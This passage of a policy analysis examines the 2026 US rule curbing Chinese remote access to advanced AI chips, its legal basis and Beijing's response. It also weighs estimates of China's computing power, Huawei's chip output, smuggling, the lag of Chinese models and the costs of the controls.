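A second provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be diverted. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips there, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers with an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which fits the administration's wish to export the whole American AI stack.

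National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS will also consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with Washington. The commerce secretary can add countries.

Data centres that already gave Chinese companies more computing power than permitted have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also makes it harder for factories to show that an advanced chip made for a designer in certain countries is not meant for a data centre.

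BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework, 18 months after promising not to enforce it. This removed the framework's country groups and its general control on model weights, but BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The replacement covers fewer countries but is stricter in one respect, because it also limits renting chips for smaller models and for running finished ones, which the Framework did not restrict.

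### The Treasury, Commerce and Nvidia

BIS announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale took the wording as a sign of the split between agencies over whether to issue the rule.

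News reports support that reading. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had challenged Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in the Situation Room earlier in November, according to a CNN report cited in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Politico reported that Bessent had pushed the rule through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had said that Commerce was finishing the rule itself, and suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Commerce may have had its own draft before the Treasury took over.

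Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports linked him to a person who had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips. According to VOA, the New York Times reported that US authorities believed Chinese intelligence had recruited the person. China rejects the report. CNN reported that the Commerce and Justice Departments had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into companies suspected of diverting chips to China.

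In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Rush Doshi, the China specialist who had opposed the H200 sales, said the controversy had driven it. The controversy can't be the whole explanation, because The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported in late August that a small group in the administration was working on such a rule. The scandal probably explains why the rule came out when it did, days before Trump met Xi. The Democrats' midterm victory had also made a congressional investigation of Commerce more likely.

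Trump himself did not seem much stricter than before. The chief executive he helped bring back was one of the most influential supporters of selling chips to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in a Fox News interview during his trip to Shenzhen that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This is close to the sliding scale that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022.

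### Can BIS do this without a new law?

The published objections came largely from law firms that advise the industry. The most serious objection is that the Export Control Reform Act may not give BIS the power it claims. BIS gets round its old advice by treating a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a "transfer" of the chips within the country. But the chips don't move, and they may still belong to the same company.

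The argument is weakest for services that were running before the rule, because they involve no new transfer and no change in use. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the required licences would lift. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also treats BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable. Those statements matter to operators because BIS says companies that broke the older rule should report themselves.

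WilmerHale calls the 12-million limit notably low, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the limit and on how BIS adds up linked sites. An operator might have to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest of its network. Smaller operators would also have to investigate who owns their customers, and sometimes who their customers' own customers are.

A court might agree with some of these objections, but a data-centre operator would take a large risk by relying on that. BIS clearly has the power to control chips that have not yet left the supplier. Even if an operator ignored the deadline and won its case, BIS could still stop anyone from selling it the next generation of Nvidia chips.

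### Beijing's restrained response

On 17 November China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the same day that the rule went against what Trump and Xi had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on it (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But China's account of the Shenzhen summit two days later did not mention chips.

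China could also easily have retaliated by resuming its export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. Instead, on 24 November, it extended its suspension of those curbs several days before the deadline. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing was "having some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted, but still had many options. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, which quotes him, notes that the effect of the US curbs will depend on how thoroughly Washington enforces them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that chips rented abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

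In early December the rule was still in force as published. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, about a month before existing data centres must have their licences. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless the Senate passes it first. The AI Overwatch Act would also restrict remote access, and it could settle much of the argument over BIS's authority if Congress passes it with the defence bill.

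## What four years of controls did to China's computing power and models

The controls look much more successful judged by China's computing power than by its models. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank that had warned about rented chips, estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. But the best Chinese models were only about six months behind the best American ones, and on one well-known ranking the two countries' best models were less than 3 per cent apart. None of these figures shows what China would have built without the controls.

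### How much compute China has

Analysts estimate China's total computing power by adding up the chips that Chinese companies have bought legally, the output of Chinese factories, and what smugglers and foreign data centres have probably provided. They express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same processing speed.

The Institute for Progress did this and got 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of the *South China Morning Post*'s reporting. It expected 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 per cent from US-designed chips. The institute used these figures to argue for tighter controls.

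ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used the same method in April 2026 and concluded that China had access to about an eighth of the world's 20 million or so H100-equivalents. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that Chinese companies were renting about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad, a fifth of their total, which implies about 6 million in all. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third.

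China's own figures are lower. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports an official total of 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). By September 2026 the total had reached 2.59 million, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). Neither report gives the numerical precision used. An H100 performs about one petaflop at 16-bit precision, so if the figures use that precision, the September total equals about 2.6 million H100s.

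| Source | Date | H100-equivalents | Includes chips rented abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | about 2.5 million | Yes |
| Official Chinese figure, in 24 Chasa | September 2026 | about 2.6 million, if at 16 bits | Apparently not |
| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | October 2026 | 4.6 million | Yes |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | about 6 million | Yes |

The size of the American lead also depends on what is measured. The institute's 16-to-1 ratio is for training compute. It cannot hold for all AI compute if China had an eighth of the world's total in April, because the rest of the world combined would then have had only seven times as much as China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) compares electrical capacity instead and finds 56 gigawatts of data centres in the United States and just over 24 in China, a ratio of only 2.3 to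 1. But those figures cover whole data centres, whatever they run, and older chips do much less work with the same electricity.

### Huawei and Nvidia

Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in the Hindustan Times. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output for the year will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated 4 per cent, using the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would make two million chips.

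The Institute for Progress puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 per cent of American production. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026 gives the underlying figures as the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips from the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei. Supporters of the controls produced several of these figures, but the estimates all put Huawei's output at only a few per cent of the American total.

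SemiAnalysis calculated that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could produce tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But the chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch thinks a shortage of it is what limits Huawei now. Epoch thinks that with Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Washington restricted that memory in December 2024, and Huawei has since been using up its stocks. Only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on the dangers of advanced AI. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. The restriction may therefore reduce Huawei's output more in 2027 than it has so far, unless Chinese memory makers expand first.

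Huawei's individual chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the 2022 controls, said in ChinaTalk's 2025 interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei's best chip was slightly worse on paper than Nvidia's H100 from 2022. He compared the two companies' published plans and found that Nvidia's chip for the third quarter of 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. If Nvidia made seven or eight million of them that year, Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips to match their total computing power.

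McGuire assumed for simplicity that each company would make only its best chip, which he said was probably not accurate. He also expected Huawei to make nothing better than its 2025 chip until the end of 2027, but Huawei said in September 2026 that its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned. Epoch still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

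Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by linking more of them together. McGuire accepted that this could work with little loss of performance, but it doesn't help a company that can't make enough chips. One of China's largest data centres, in Horinger County in Inner Mongolia, uses many of Huawei's latest chips and has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American one.

### Smuggled chips

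Smuggled chips are the least certain part of any total. CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, extrapolated from known cases and estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used court cases and investigative reporting to trace nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it gives a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000.

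Trade records give partial evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs records often differ for innocent reasons, but large-scale smuggling would produce a gap like this one. In *Covert Compute*, a study by the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) also used Chinese government records and found restricted chips reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen.

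Epoch's figures imply that Chinese companies had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and domestic production at the end of 2025. They probably rented another half a million in foreign data centres at the time, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.2 million for November 2026 minus the 0.7 million that sites in Malaysia and Indonesia added during the year. Smuggled and rented chips together would then have roughly doubled the companies' computing power. This calculation combines two organisations' estimates and uses the middle of a very wide range for smuggling.

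If that estimate is even nearly right, the controls were much stricter as written than as enforced. Enforcement can make a difference. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent after Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes, or become unnecessary because Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model there and bring it back to China.

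### Why the lag is only half a year

Since 2023, Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match American ones on Epoch AI's capability index, with a range of four to 14 months. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but this analysis compares open models with closed ones regardless of country.

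The four-month figure may also understate how far the open models trail. Their average gap was 8 points, and the best score on the index rose 17 points in the 13 months to September 2026. At that rate, 8 points is about six months of progress. A lag in months can look short if measured just after a follower catches up with one American release and just before the next appears.

The Institute for Progress's estimate of six and a half months is for Chinese models specifically. It calculates that having a sixteenth of the compute should put China about 13 months behind. The lag is this short because American developers buy more chips and find better methods every year. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, the two together must make training about 13 times as effective each year.

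The institute thinks distilling American models closes about half of the remaining gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to having four times as many chips. The arithmetic fits, since a fourfold disadvantage in compute would produce half the lag of a 16-fold one. Epoch AI lists other ways a laboratory with little compute can keep up, such as copying a leader's innovations or developing better algorithms of its own.

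A country with a short lag may still lack the computing power to run many copies of its models. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, and apologised in October for limiting how much customers could use a later version. For a government that wants to use AI throughout its economy or armed forces, this shortage could matter as much as the six-month lag.

### What a 2.7 per cent gap means

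Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a second-hand account, gives the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The scores come from Arena, a website where people pick the better of two anonymous answers.

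The percentage means very little, because only differences between Arena scores matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any prediction. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that leads by d points has an expected share of wins of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

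That is still a narrow lead, but it mostly reflects ordinary users' questions, which two good models may both answer well. Small differences matter more in long tasks. If one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 98 per cent, and neither can correct a mistake, the first completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time and the second about 13 per cent.

Tests of harder work show larger gaps. Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, found that the American lead in coding agents was large and did not appear to be shrinking. Heffernan also reports that a joint assessment by the American and British governments found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. The American government has an interest in concluding that its country's companies are ahead, but the gap in coding agents supports the same conclusion. For the officials who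 worried about Mythos, a cyber test is also much more relevant than a ranking of chatbots by popularity.

### China without the controls

The effect of the controls can only be estimated, because nobody can observe a China that had free access to American chips after 2022. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, published by the Institute for Progress, Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no chips there and nobody smuggled any. If Nvidia could sell China its B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chips, the ratio would fall below four. In the most aggressive export scenario, China would acquire slightly more than the United States.

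Saif Khan, who co-wrote the paper, had worked on the controls in the Biden White House. The estimate also depends on China buying the chips Washington allows, but when Washington allowed the H200, Beijing left hundreds of thousands in Hong Kong.

The controls do not explain the whole gap, because Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies would spend $764 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Chan told Congress that limited access to capital, as well as to compute, constrains Chinese developers. Even without controls, companies with less than a seventh of the money would have bought far fewer chips. But the controls cause some of the spending gap, since Chinese companies cannot spend money on chips that suppliers are not allowed to sell them.

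The best before-and-after evidence concerns Huawei. In 2019 it designed what McGuire calls the most powerful AI chip in the world on paper, and TSMC manufactured it. After the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, McGuire says, the company made no AI chips until 2024, and then produced a substantially worse one. McGuire is defending a policy he helped make. The interruption also ended, as Epoch AI cites reports that Huawei manufactured 200,000 AI chips in 2024. But the interruption is hard to explain without the controls.

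Chinese developers also say a lack of chips is holding them back. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the *Wall Street Journal* that shortages of computing power had repeatedly slowed their research in the past year. After the November rule on rented chips, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. These admissions are useful because companies rarely like to tell investors they are falling behind. But American companies complain of shortages too. Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet demand in 2026 or 2027.

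Critics argue the controls backfired. Huawei lost its best manufacturer but gained a protected market, because Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia have to help make domestic chips work. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the *Wall Street Journal* that tighter restrictions could speed up Chinese chipmaking, though she did not expect quick results.

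The chip shortage may also have pushed Chinese companies towards efficient models that they give away. Those models are spreading through data centres full of American chips (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). But giving models away wins users more easily than revenue. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

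Responding to the argument about Huawei, Mike Kuiken, vice-chair of the congressional commission on China, said Beijing had already decided not to depend on foreign technology. China's 2014 chip plans support him. The controls cannot have created that ambition, but they may have persuaded private companies to pursue it. To show that the policy backfired, critics would need evidence that it sped up China's move to chip independence by enough to outweigh the compute China lost in the meantime.

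The November rule may allow a better test of whether a lack of Nvidia chips is holding Chinese developers back, because it affects some developers more than others. Paul Triolo, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its chips. If the lack of Nvidia chips is the cause, Moonshot and Alibaba should now slow down more than the other two. If all four slow down about equally, the cause is more likely to be something that affects them all, such as American measures against distillation.

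V5 will test the critics' case. If a model trained mainly on Huawei chips stayed within six months of the American leaders, that would suggest the controls had bought less time than their supporters hoped. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If Huawei's output grows well beyond Epoch's forecast, the domestic effort is advancing faster than expected, though that would not prove that the controls were the reason.

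### Were the newest measures already working?

On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported that new American measures were slowing two of China's best-known developers, Zhipu and Moonshot. According to the report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but had not. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign computing power.

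Only part of this had happened. One unnamed person partly blamed GLM-5.5's delay on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and another said the same safeguards had slowed Moonshot. The effects of the chip rule were still forecasts, because it had been in force for a week and data centres already serving Chinese customers had until February to get licences. Moonshot expected a complete cut-off to double the interval between its models, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027.

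The evidence for the existing delay is thin too. Models often miss their planned release month, and Zhipu released a smaller one, GLM-5.4, the same week. The explanation is still plausible. Kyle Chan told VOA that measures against distillation hurt sooner because they affect post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's performance on particular tasks. Limits on rented chips mainly affect the long first stage of training a new flagship.

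Chinese companies were also adapting. Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, and was looking for computing power in Europe. ChinaTalk estimated that every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule actually blocks would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little more than a month by the end of 2028, so the six-month delay in the title of its analysis would require blocking roughly half. Even then, Chinese models would probably be delayed by less than six months, for the same reasons that their lag is shorter than the gap in chips.

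### Lost sales, allies and minerals

American companies have lost a large market, but how much that cost them depends on whether other buyers wanted the chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without a decision. At $20,000 each, the price Dario Amodei assumed for an earlier batch of Nvidia chips, the order would be worth about $22 billion. Nvidia can sell most of these chips elsewhere as long as American cloud companies cannot get enough. The cost would be much greater if demand fell after Chinese customers had switched to Huawei.

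Some American sales have no such replacement ready. Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in Indonesia and must find another customer for the data centre. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a *Financial Times* report that Reuters cited.

The controls have also hurt companies in allied countries. ASML and Tokyo Electron have lost sales of chipmaking machines, and their governments have argued with Washington over the limits. In November 2026 TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments of chips designed by Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Baidu. The November rule's stricter checks on factories even affected Xiaomi's phone chips.

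China has retaliated mainly with minerals. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. Its limits on rare earths in 2025 were a response to American tariffs as well as to the chip controls. Beijing has suspended the ban on the three minerals but can reinstate it, and American officials now have to consider that before they tighten the chip controls again.
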